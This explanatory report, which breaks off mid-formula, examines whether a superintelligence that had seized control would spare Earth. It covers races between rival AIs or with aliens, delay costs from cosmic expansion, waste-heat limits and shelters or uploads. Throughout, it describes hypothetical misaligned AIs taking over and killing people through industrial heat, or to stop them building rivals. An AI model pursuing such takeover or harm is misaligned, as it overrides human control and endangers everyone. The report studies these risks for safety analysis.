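# Whether races against rival AIs or alien civilizations would make it costly for a superintelligence to spare Earth

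## The claim that rivals make time valuable

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether a superintelligence that took control of the world would kill the people in it, and part of the disagreement concerns competition. Leaving Earth habitable takes time. An AI without rivals could accept the delay and lose almost nothing, but an AI with rivals might lose a good deal, because they could get to resources first. The rivals might be other AIs on Earth or alien civilizations spreading from elsewhere in the universe.

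This report follows MIRI's *The Problem* in using "superintelligence" to mean an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group that expects human extinction if anyone builds such a system with anything like present methods. A superintelligence is misaligned if its goals are not the ones its developers intended. It could then end up "pursuing goals that no human being desires", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts it. The usual worry is an AI that is indifferent to people and has a use for matter and energy.

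Such an AI's industry could kill people as a by-product. Suppose the AI builds factories that build more factories, doubling its industrial base again and again, and every factory gives off heat and waste. MIRI thinks this growth could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months, even if the AI is too powerful to regard humans as a threat. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that an AI that wrapped the Sun in solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would leave the biosphere to freeze. Heat and waste seem the nearer danger, since they require only fast industrial growth on Earth.

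### Cheap, but not instant

A common argument is that an AI could leave Earth alone and give up very little, because the universe is large and Earth is small. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, estimates how much sunlight the AI would lose. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so an AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky did not think such a small loss was a reason to expect an AI to spare Earth. He compared the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who does not give people $77, about the same fraction of his $170 billion, merely because he can afford it.

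*Sparing Earth* means leaving the planet habitable, or at least keeping its existing population alive, while the AI expands. A case for humanity's survival has to show both that this would take few of the AI's resources and that the AI would have a motive to give them up. The motive could come from the AI's goals or from its dealings with others. If sparing Earth takes few enough resources, a *small motive* is sufficient, meaning a reason to spare humanity for which an AI would give up only a tiny fraction of its resources.

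An AI that spared Earth would lose more from delay than from lost sunlight. Leaving a gap for Earth in a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would give up a sliver of one star's output, which an AI that had spread to other galaxies would hardly notice. But holding back its factories to keep Earth from overheating would delay everything the AI did afterward. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* in 2025, thinks this slowdown is probably the main way that keeping people alive would reduce an AI's resources.

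Even a lone AI has some reason to hurry. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so the longer an AI waits to launch probes, the fewer galaxies they can ever reach. Soares mentions that an AI could burn the biosphere for energy, use that energy to think faster or build faster probes, and reach a few extra galaxies. But a short delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could otherwise reach, perhaps a billionth or less. So an AI would need a reason other than cosmic expansion to put a high value on a month.

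### Christiano's objection and Soares's reply

The discussion of rivals began in the comments under Soares's post. Soares had tried to show why an AI with no regard for humans would kill them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the post lacked quantities. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more than that on things they barely care about, including respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano argued that because the AI would gain so little, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the extra resources, and Soares had not discussed whether an AI would have such a preference.

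Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. He considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. AIs at war may need to develop fast, or to take what humans have, to win. Developing a couple of days faster hardly changes what AIs as a whole get in the long run, but it can give one of them "a much larger share of total resources". He ranked plain indifference last, below killings by weaker AIs during the takeover and AIs with unusual preferences, such as a dislike of humans or a wish to turn Earth in particular into a data centre.

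A made-up example shows how both halves of Christiano's claim can be true. Two AIs are each on course to get half of all resources. One slows down for a month to keep Earth liveable and ends up with 40%, while the other gets 60%. The total changes by no more than a billionth, but the AI that slowed down loses a fifth of what it would have had. This is a *share loss*, a loss to one competitor that is a gain to another. The *delay cost* is the fraction of its eventual resources that an AI loses by starting its expansion later. Competition raises this from a billionth to a fifth for the same one-month delay.

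Soares replied briefly that he did not particularly expect drawn-out resource fights. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to overcome all others and end the competition. He did not dispute the logic of Christiano's point. An AI that wins within days can take its time afterwards, but if several AIs are *peers*, strong enough that none can quickly defeat another, haste may remain valuable for as long as they compete. The two men disagreed about which of these situations to expect, and neither argued the matter further in the thread.

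Soares is much more pessimistic than Christiano about human survival, yet he gives the competition argument little weight, while Christiano relies on it. They differ in what they expect from the small motive. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expected it to build an optimized copy of humanity, which he did not count as survival. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that an AI that preferred to preserve humans would probably want to make some edits to them. If no AI has a motive to keep people as they are, people die with or without a race. Competition matters to someone who thinks the small motive is likely and wants to know what could override it.

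Greenblatt estimates in his notes that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach, and he concludes that an extremely weak motive to do so could be enough to prevent mass death from industrial expansion. He allows three exceptions. The first is an AI so impatient that a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of what it values. The second is an AI that makes mistakes or never gets round to such a small priority. The third is a massive industrial race between AIs that for some reason cannot coordinate, in which any one AI that tried to keep humans alive would lose a substantial fraction of its resources.

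Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that a small motive exists and puts the combined probability of the exceptions at about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. He gives no separate figure for the race, and he describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. His estimates are mainly useful as evidence that someone broadly optimistic about small motives still takes the exceptions seriously.

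### The argument in five premises

Christiano and Greenblatt each give the argument in a few lines. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Sparing Earth takes time.
2. The AI has rivals.
3. Lost time becomes lost share.
4. The rivals do not agree to spare Earth.
5. The loss exceeds the AI's motive to spare Earth.

If all five premises hold, the AI lets Earth die even though it has some motive to spare it. Let *m* be the largest fraction of its eventual resources that the AI would give up to spare Earth, and let *L*(*T*) be the fraction it would lose by delaying for a time *T*. The AI spares Earth when *L*(*T*) is smaller than *m*. The first premise implies that *T* is greater than zero, the next three are reasons for *L*(*T*) to be large, and the last implies that *L*(*T*) exceeds *m*.

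The first premise weakens if the AI can move people into shelters, or copy their minds into computers, and then build at full speed. The fourth premise is needed because an AI's loss depends on what its rivals do. If both AIs in the example above wait a month, neither gains on the other, and each again loses only a billionth. But each would do better by breaking an agreement to wait while the other kept it. AIs could also make peace without agreeing to spare Earth. One commenter under Soares's post remarked that several AIs could divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

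The fifth premise is less demanding than Greenblatt's wording suggests. The loss only has to exceed what the AI would give up to spare Earth; it need not be a substantial fraction of the AI's resources. If an AI would give up a billionth of its resources, a loss of one part in a million is a thousand times too large. But Greenblatt gives about a 30% chance that the AI would give up more than a thousandth, and such an AI would accept a delay that lost it a ten-thousandth. The argument therefore applies to a middle range of AIs, which would spare Earth if they lost almost nothing by it, but not if a race made the loss larger than they would accept.

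The argument depends most on its third premise, and the closest formal work on that premise deals with resources given away, not with time. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026), AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that leaves humans a share grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, so the uncaring variants spread unless monitors catch and penalize them, with an expected penalty at least as large as the share given away. Mohseni also treats care for humans as a public good. Every AI that values human welfare benefits when another AI provides for humans, so each would prefer that another AI give up the resources. In this model, a single AI that has resources and cares too little is enough to reduce the human share, in finite time, to or below what people need to live as well as they did before AI.

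"In finite time" can mean a very long time, however. Suppose sparing Earth takes a billionth of an AI's resources in each round of growth. An uncaring rival that started with equal resources would then need about a billion rounds to have twice as much as the AI. No industry doubles that many times, since thirty doublings already multiply it a billionfold. A recurring loss that small cannot decide a race, though a delay can if something magnifies its effect, for example if resources double many times a month or if whoever arrives first keeps what is there.

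Rivalry might even help people. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that if humans can flee from one superintelligence to another, competition for them limits how much any one of them takes. This works only as long as humans produce something worth competing for. Mohseni models AIs bidding for human partners and finds that the bidding raises the human share no higher than the fraction of an AI's output that depends on human help. That fraction falls to zero as AIs stop needing people, and an AI ready to expand into space presumably no longer needs them.

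The alien version of the argument has the same five premises but needs different numbers. Alien civilizations would compete with the AI for galaxies rather than for factories on Earth, and if the AI set out a month late, they would reach a few of the contested galaxies first. How many they reached first would depend on how far away they started and how fast each side travels, and much less on how quickly either side's industry doubles. Agreement also looks harder, since two civilizations may not know of each other until their frontiers are close.

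### Races, fights and impatience

Christiano's comment contains three different reasons for an AI to hurry, and later discussion often runs them together.

The five premises describe a race for resources. In such a race, the slower AI survives and keeps what it has taken, but it ends up with less, and its loss grows with the length of the delay.

In a fight for survival, the loser may lose everything. Delay then matters because it affects the AI's odds of winning, and even a small drop in those odds is a large expected loss when everything the AI has is at stake. An AI at war could also kill people for reasons unrelated to delay. It could seize what they live on, kill some of them to make its threats believable, or kill them to stop them from building another superintelligence. Soares considers this last reason sufficient even for an AI that has no rivals yet. Greenblatt doubts that small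 motives to spare people would prevent many deaths of this kind. Christiano moves within a few lines from a fight, in which AIs need resources to win a war, to a race, in which one AI gets a larger share of the total.

An impatient AI, one that values resources less the later they arrive, loses by waiting even if it is alone in the universe. A little impatience is enough to cross Greenblatt's threshold of a millionth per month. At a discount rate of 1% a year, which is modest by the standards of human finance, a month's delay reduces the value of the resources by about eight parts in ten thousand. Such an AI might look as if it were racing, but a truce with its rivals would not slow it down. Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes a takeover less likely. Much of what the AI would gain may have lost its value by the time it is in control, and an AI in a hurry has more reason to accept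 a deal that humans can offer it now.

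## What a delay costs an AI with no rivals

An AI with no rivals still loses something by waiting, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Astronomers know the expansion rate well enough to calculate this loss, unlike most quantities in this debate.

### How galaxies go out of reach

Cosmologists describe the expansion of space with a scale factor, *a*(*t*), which they set to 1 for the present day. When it reaches 2, galaxies that gravity does not hold together will be twice as far apart as they are now. Dividing a distance by the scale factor gives the *co-moving distance*, which stays nearly constant between these galaxies as space expands. A probe travelling at constant speed covers less co-moving distance each year. A light-year of travel covers one co-moving light-year today, but only half of one when the scale factor is 2.

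If the expansion keeps accelerating, this progress shrinks so quickly that even an endless journey covers a finite co-moving distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the limit for light leaving Earth now at 16.5 billion light-years. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017), the physicist S. Jay Olson uses slightly different measurements and gets 16.7 billion. This distance is the radius of the *reachable universe* for a probe moving at almost the speed of light. Most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field already lie outside it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). We can still see them because the light reaching us left them long ago.

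### The calculation

Let *R* be the co-moving distance that light can still cover:

*R* = *c* ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*), from now to the end of time, ≈ 16.7 billion light-years

A probe that leaves late misses the first part of this integral. The scale factor will stay very close to 1 for thousands of years, so each year of delay takes one light-year off the radius. The volume goes with the cube of the radius, and the fraction lost by a delay of *T* years is therefore

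*L*(*T*) = 1 − (1 − *T*/*R*)³ ≈ 3*T*/*R*

For a one-year delay, this comes to 3 divided by 16.7 billion, or about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which agrees with Ord's figure of about one part in 5 billion. For a one-month delay, it is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or one part in 67 billion.

Real probes would travel slower than light, but this hardly changes the fraction of reachable galaxies lost to a delay. A probe travelling at a constant fraction *v* of light speed can reach a radius of *vR*, and each year of delay shortens that radius by *v* light-years. A delay of *T* years therefore loses a fraction 3*vT*/*vR* of the galaxies, and *v* cancels. At a tenth of light speed, an AI would reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, but a month's delay would lose it the same share of them. Ord finds that this holds for any speed above about 2% of light speed. Below that, the result depends on how galaxies are distributed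 around the starting point.

Converting the fraction into a number of galaxies requires an estimate of how many are reachable, and estimates differ. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach at light speed. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives about 4 billion, taken from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The table uses Ord's estimate.

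| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0000000015% | about 0.3 |
| 1 year | 0.000000018% | about 3 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | about 4 million |
| 100 million years | 2% | about 400 million |
| 1 billion years | 20% | about 4 billion |

These are averages. Gravity binds galaxies into groups and clusters, which become unreachable together, so an AI that delayed by a month would usually lose nothing but would occasionally lose a whole cluster.

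Late arrival also wastes starlight, because stars in every galaxy burn for longer before anyone collects their output. A star like the Sun shines for around ten billion years, so a one-year delay wastes about one part in ten billion of its output, roughly half the fraction of galaxies lost. The wasted starlight matters much less if an AI can extract energy from matter itself. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy.

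Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research, "well less than one billionth" of long-run resources, therefore holds up if the delay is about a month. It fits a one-year delay less well, because that would lose nearly a fifth of a billionth. The same formula can be used to calculate how long an AI could wait, given the share of its resources it is willing to give up. A trillionth would allow two days, a billionth five and a half years, and a millionth more than five thousand years. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people only as uploads, minds copied into computers, might take around a trillionth, so even an AI willing to give up only that much might do it.

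### If dark energy is changing

The calculation assumes that dark energy, whatever drives the acceleration, has a constant density. But the first three years of data from a galaxy survey, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), combined with other observations, suggest that dark energy has been weakening. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) puts the original evidence at between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars is used. By August 2026 the evidence looked somewhat weaker, as *SPT-3G D1* (2026) reports that two of the three catalogues now give less than 3 standard deviations. Cosmologists still disagree. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, who is "very convinced" that dark energy is weakening, and George Efstathiou, who is even more certain that the DESI team has misread its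 data. A separate 2025 claim that the expansion is not accelerating at all was a false alarm, according to Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026).

The dispute matters to a lone AI only because it affects *R*. If dark energy fades and the acceleration ends for good, *R* grows. Ord explains that the limit on reach can even disappear, and then a probe launched late would still eventually get everywhere, unless alien civilizations were there first. Wang and Mota (2025), in *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?*, doubt that DESI's evidence is robust, but they too think that matter will probably dominate the universe's future. In that future, a lone AI would lose less by delaying than in the baseline.

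An AI would lose more by waiting if the universe were going to collapse, because it would have a deadline. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) fits the data with a simple model of dark energy and finds a 93.8% probability, given the model's assumptions, that the universe eventually stops expanding and collapses. The universe doesn't collapse in the single best fit, however, and the probability comes with no date. In the best fit of the model in *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye 2025), the universe ends at an age of 33 billion years, about 19 billion years from now. A month is one part in 230 billion of that time. If distances no more than doubled before the collapse, light could still cover at least 9.6 billion co-moving light-years, and a month's delay would lose the AI at most 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ of the galaxies it could reach, less than twice the baseline.

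A month's delay would lose a billionth of what the AI could reach only if *R* were as small as 250 million light-years. None of these models gives an *R* anywhere near that small, so the baseline seems accurate to within a small factor. If it is badly wrong, it is probably too high.

### Whether so small a loss is negligible

Ord thinks the relative loss is what matters for most purposes. On that view, a lone AI should worry far more about whether its expansion succeeds than about when it starts. A year of extra care would be worth it if it raised the chance of success by one part in 5 billion, and an improvement of 1% would justify waiting about 50 million years. An AI could easily want more than a month to test its probes, and if it held back its factories on Earth during that time, sparing the planet might not delay it at all.

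But the same reasoning can count against humanity, because almost any other consideration would outweigh such a small loss. If leaving people alive gave them even a one-in-50-billion chance of wrecking the AI's plans, for instance by building a rival, that risk would matter more to the AI than the lost month. The galaxies lost to delay are a poor reason to kill people, but the AI could still have other reasons that are good from its point of view.

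The loss is also large in absolute terms, and some AIs might care about that. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit and each star it gets to use as a gain of 1,000, and thought it would slow down its industry to avoid killing people. With Ord's numbers, it would slow down for less than half an hour. Eight billion deaths would weigh as much as eight million stars, and the reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars, of which a month's delay loses at least 15 billion.

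So the smallness of the fraction helps only if the AI's concern for people grows with its wealth. That could happen if the AI sets aside a share of its resources for minor goals, or if it values each extra galaxy less than the one before. An AI that has a fixed regard for eight billion people and values each extra galaxy as much as the last has too much to gain elsewhere. When Greenblatt and Christiano write of a *small motive*, they implicitly assume an AI whose concern grows with its wealth. People do tend to give more to charity as they get richer, which lends the assumption some support, but nobody knows whether AIs would be like this.

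Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* makes a more basic objection, that being able to afford a gift is no reason to give it. He adds that if Bernard Arnault, the billionaire in his example, gave $77 to one random cause after another, Arnault's money would run out before he reached three billion causes, and there are far more possible causes than that. An AI could likewise have the resources for 67 billion favours, each using as much as a month's delay would, and still do none for humanity. An AI that did care about humanity would not need a vast universe to be generous. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and Yudkowsky estimates that 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would keep everyone alive.

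In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one commenter replied to the billionaire analogy that humanity is hardly a random cause, since an AI trained on human writing would know a great deal about people and there is only one humanity to preserve. Another pointed out that humans spend some effort on endangered species and on historical objects with no further use. These are fair answers to the point about random giving. Yudkowsky denies that an AI would have a motive to spare humanity, and these replies make that motive more plausible. The size of the universe doesn't affect whether an AI would have it.

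### Impatient AIs

The figures so far leave out impatience. If an AI values a galaxy less the later it reaches it, at a steady rate *r* per year, a delay of *T* years loses a fraction 1 − e^(−*rT*) of the total value, or roughly *rT* when *rT* is small. This adds to the loss from cosmic expansion, and exceeds it once *r* passes about two parts in ten billion a year. At 1% a year, a month's delay loses over fifty million times as much value as it would for a patient AI.

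Greenblatt's threshold of a millionth per month corresponds to a discount rate of 0.0012% a year. An AI at that threshold would take nearly 58,000 years to discount a resource by half. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so this AI would value it at less than a trillionth of what it would be worth if the AI could use it today. The billions of galaxies that made the delay seem insignificant therefore add almost nothing to the total. Such an AI cares mainly about what it can do with the Sun and the nearer stars, and Earth's material and a month of factory growth are a much larger share of that. A commenter under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raised this case, suggesting that an AI with any discount rate above zero might turn the biosphere into computers at once rather than wait for the sake of humans it valued only slightly.

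Greenblatt's point that impatience also makes a takeover less likely is strongest for very impatient AIs. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a decade-long takeover would reduce the value of what the AI could gain by only about a tenth, while each month spent sparing Earth would still lose it far more than a billionth. At a wide range of discount rates, from thousandths of a percent to a few percent a year, an AI could be patient enough to seize power but too impatient to wait for people if it had only a small motive to spare them. It would have less to gain than a patient AI, since distant galaxies would be worth nothing to it, but the Sun alone gives off some thirty trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Humans who wanted to make a deal with such an AI would probably have to offer it some of the Sun's power.

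### Gains from waiting

Some AIs might have a reason to wait. An AI that mainly wants to compute has to erase information, and by Landauer's principle the least energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature. The universe is cooling as it expands. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years its background radiation will be a trillionth as warm as today, so the same energy could run a trillion times as much computation. He treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may never work reliably in such cold, and notes that Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned whether waiting is useful at all.

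Even if an AI could compute more by saving its energy until the universe is colder, it would still want to collect that energy early, before the galaxies that hold it recede out of reach. A delay might matter very little, though, to an AI that wanted to run one enormous computation and bring the answer together in one place. Distant galaxies would have to send back their results within about 150 billion years, while the universe was still fairly warm, and Ord finds that a billion of them might then add no more than a single galaxy could compute by waiting. Such an AI could do nearly all its work in one cluster of galaxies that gravity will hold together, so it would lose almost nothing by starting a month late.

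## How long sparing Earth would hold an AI up

The one-month delay in these calculations is a guess. The real delay would depend on what an AI had to avoid doing to keep people alive, which is probably mainly producing too much heat.

### The heat limit

Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space, as the physicist Tom Murphy explains on the blog Do the Math, and it radiates faster only if it gets hotter. Better technology doesn't change this. Murphy points out that if power plants on Earth matched the Sun's output, Earth's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's, because Earth has less surface to radiate from.

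Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and people use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Waste heat would therefore reach 1% of absorbed sunlight once energy use had grown sixtyfold, which takes about six doublings. The power a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth's average surface temperature, now about 288 kelvin (15°C), would settle near

*T* = 288 × (1 + *W*/*S*)^(1/4)

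where *W* is the waste heat and *S* is the absorbed sunlight.

| Doublings of energy use from today | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 0.8°C |
| 9 | 9% | 6°C |
| 12 | 70% | 40°C |
| 14 | 270% | 110°C |

The formula keeps the strength of the greenhouse effect fixed. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the warming after six doublings would probably be nearer 2°C. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), which studies how growing energy use could harm the biosphere and eventually remove a planet's liquid water, uses 6°C and 42°C as danger thresholds. Only about six doublings would take the warming from a mild effect on the climate to the higher threshold. If energy use doubled every month, an AI would reach the first row of the table in half a year and the third in a year.

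Solar panels on the ground heat the planet less than nuclear power does, because most of the sunlight they capture would have turned into heat anyway. But they take up land. Binder (2026), in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, calculates that panels on all of Earth's land would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, 300 times what people use now. Energy use would reach that level after only eight doublings, and the panels would leave no room for farms or forests. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the ceiling for solar power on Earth higher, at around 3,000 times today's energy use, but that adds fewer than four doublings. It estimates that solar power in space could supply a billion times more than that.

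An AI that wanted to keep growing past this point would have to build in space or make Earth uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to ruin the planet. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, their best guess about a superintelligence near the limits of technology is that it would, among other things, use the oceans as coolant and boil them. The oceans would be attractive for this because they could absorb roughly as much heat before boiling dry as Earth absorbs from sunlight in a thousand years.

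The oceans would also delay the damage. The climate would take years to reach the temperatures in the table. Suppose an AI's energy use doubled every ten days until its waste heat equalled all the sunlight Earth absorbs. The heat released by then would warm the top 50 metres of the ocean by only about 2°C, although the land would heat up sooner. So a fast-growing AI could briefly overshoot the limit without killing everyone, provided it then moved its industry elsewhere. It would have to move quickly, because three more doublings over the next 30 days would release another seven times as much heat.

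### Smaller sacrifices

Avoiding air pollution could slow an AI considerably if it had to work with present-day technology. Binder estimates that an economy in which robots and computers did all the work could double about every seven years at best with today's energy sources, but about every seventeen with electricity from today's solar panels. Over six doublings, avoiding fossil fuels would delay the AI by five years. The gap disappears if the AI can build the lighter, short-lived solar system that Binder designs for rapid growth, which could double in ten days to a month.

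Sparing the biosphere would delay an AI much less. Soares estimates in *But why would the AI kill us?* that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area, though he was recalling the figure and had not checked it for years. If the figure is right, an AI that spared the biosphere would forgo a one-time gain of about ten days' sunlight.

Leaving most of the crust unmined would hardly slow an AI down at first. A solar power system of Binder's design that supplied 10¹⁵ watts would need 884 million tonnes of copper, and known reserves are 980 million tonnes. Copper would therefore start to run short at about the size where heat becomes a problem, and past that size an AI has reason to mine other planets anyway.

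Leaving a gap for Earth in a Dyson sphere would cause an AI almost no delay. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* estimates how much sunlight the AI would lose, and at that rate a project that used the Sun's whole output for six hours would finish about ten microseconds late. But the solar collectors would also give off heat. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy from them in infrared as it now gets from the Sun, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. The AI would have to aim the heat elsewhere or shade Earth from it.

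If the AI feared that the survivors might build a rival, it would also have to guard them. A commenter on Soares's post thought that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what the people themselves need. Even if the guards used ten times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on, that would be less than 1% of the power an AI could use before its waste heat reached 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

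### Building in space

Whether the heat limit delays an AI by much depends on how soon it could expand without Earth. In the best-known calculation, *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether a future humanity with self-copying machines could send probes to every reachable galaxy. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power machines that dig up the planet and throw the material into orbit. There it becomes more solar collectors, which power more digging. They allow five years to turn each batch of rock into working collectors, and assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material. Even so, they calculate that dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the digging done in the last four.

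The probes need very little material. In the version with fusion rockets, each weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel for slowing down at its destination, and carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from local rock. The project sends two probes to each of 760 million galaxies. Together they weigh less than a ten-billionth of what Mercury does, and launching them takes six hours of the Sun's output. If each carried a 500-tonne payload, the paper's upper bound, instead of the 30-gram machine, the launches would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

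Almost none of this has to come from Earth. At the weight Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the first square kilometre of collectors would weigh about 4,000 tonnes. If an AI kept its waste heat to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, put a tenth of its power into launches and wasted nine-tenths of that, it could still send about 17 million tonnes a day out of Earth's gravity. The heat limit would not stop it from starting to build in space, but it would have less material to start with than an AI that let Earth overheat.

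### Estimates of the delay

Christiano, in the comments under Soares's post, guessed that keeping Earth liveable would slow an AI by "more like a month than a year". He said the delay would depend a lot on how AI abilities took off, and that views like MIRI's, which he found implausible, would suggest hours or days. Greenblatt wrote in his notes for Redwood Research that keeping people physically alive would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. Both figures are personal judgements rather than results from a model. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has worked out how long Dyson swarms or interstellar probes would take to build, even given very capable AI. Epoch could think of only one public example of the kind of work it wants, Binder's on energy.

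A rough calculation shows what the guesses imply. An AI that keeps growing on Earth until the average surface temperature reaches the boiling point of water can double its industry about seven and a half more times than one that stops when its waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight. If it can therefore start in space with an industry that much larger, the AI that stopped earlier is delayed by however long seven and a half doublings take in space.

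| Doubling time | Source of the figure | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar, robot factories with current technology | 7.5 years |
| 7 months | Armstrong and Sandberg, average over the Mercury project | about 4 years |
| 1 month | Binder, slow end | 7.5 months |
| 10 days | Binder, fast end | 75 days |
| 3 days | Davidson and Hadshar, nanotechnology | about 3 weeks |

The first and last rows come from *The industrial explosion* by Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who expect robots to copy themselves about once a year at first and eventually, with molecular machines, in days or weeks. Binder's figures cover only the power supply and the factories that build it, and he warns that chips and robots may take longer.

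On this calculation, a month's delay implies that industry doubles about every four days, which is faster than Binder thinks a solar-powered economy could grow. For a delay of only hours, it would have to double every hour or two. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but Binder notes that they can't generate electricity or hold up large structures. So Christiano and Greenblatt seem to assume either that the technology is very advanced or that an AI gains little by starting in space with a larger industry.

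Such an AI is quite plausible. Seven and a half doublings are a small part of the 55 or so that Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors go through, and an AI could start work on Mercury long before Earth got hot. Much of its schedule might also depend on steps that a bigger start wouldn't speed up, such as flying to Mercury or getting new designs to work. It could shorten the delay further by letting Earth warm by 6°C, which would be terrible for people but would not kill all of them. It would then give up about four and a half doublings instead of seven and a half. But machines could be built to run above the boiling point of water, in which case an AI that spared Earth would give up more doublings.

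An AI with no rivals would lose little more than a billionth of the reachable universe even if sparing Earth delayed it by seven and a half years. In a race, however, a delay of several years could lose it a much larger share than a delay of a month.

### An intact Earth, shelters or uploads

An AI could also save people without saving the planet. Greenblatt distinguishes between preserving Earth, keeping people physically alive in shelters while the oceans boil, and keeping them only as uploads. He expects each to take fewer resources than the one before.

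To keep Earth intact, the AI has to limit its industry there for as long as a bigger one would help it. Building shelters is a single large project, and once it is finished the AI can run its factories as hot as it likes. If the shelters take days to build and preserving Earth would mean holding back for months, a race could rule out preserving Earth and still leave the AI willing to build shelters.

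Whether building shelters would take an AI only days depends on how many people it shelters. Suppose, for illustration, that each person needs ten tonnes of steel. Shelters for eight billion people would then use about 42 years of the world's present steel output. If steel output had grown as much as energy use, the shelters would use eight months of output after six doublings and one month after nine. By then Earth would be on its way to 6°C of warming, so the AI could not delay building them much longer. Sheltering everyone might therefore delay the AI about as much as leaving Earth alone. But shelters for ten thousand people would use only half an hour of today's steel output. One commenter under *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argued that an AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival would not pay to move them into a space habitat once air and food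 had become expensive products. This objection is much stronger for eight billion people than for ten thousand.

An AI with a weak wish for humanity to continue might thus save a small group and let nearly everyone else die. Greenblatt's estimates are consistent with this. He puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at about 25%, and the chance it kills everyone at 15%.

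Storing uploads would take hardly any material. Armstrong and Sandberg take 100 terabytes as a reasonable estimate for the connections in a human brain, and at the highest density they consider, with data written in the atoms of a diamond, all of humanity would fit into about 130 grams. Running the minds would take energy, but the AI could wait until after the race to do that. The hard part is scanning eight billion brains before the planet overheats, and nobody knows how long that would take. If scanning held up everything else, then at the rate of loss in the earlier example of two racing AIs, the slower one would lose about 0.03% of its resources in an hour, which an AI willing to give up a thousandth would accept but one willing to give up only a billionth would not.

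Many people would not call this survival. A person may doubt that a copy of their mind would be them, and a stored mind that nobody ever runs has no life. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states, but he counts that "pretty squarely" as death if their bodies are destroyed in the process.

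## What a delay costs in a growth race between AIs on Earth

An AI's loss from waiting in a race depends on how much its rival grows in the meantime. In a month, the rival's industry grows by about 6% if it doubles every year, and twentyfold if it doubles every week.

### The share formula

Suppose that two AIs start with equal industries, and that each industry doubles every *T* months until the two AIs have claimed all the resources available. Each AI then keeps what it has claimed. If one of them pauses for *d* months to spare Earth, it is *d*/*T* doublings behind when it resumes. Both grow at the same rate after that, so the gap never closes, and the rival ends up with 2^(*d*/*T*) times as much. The AI that paused gets

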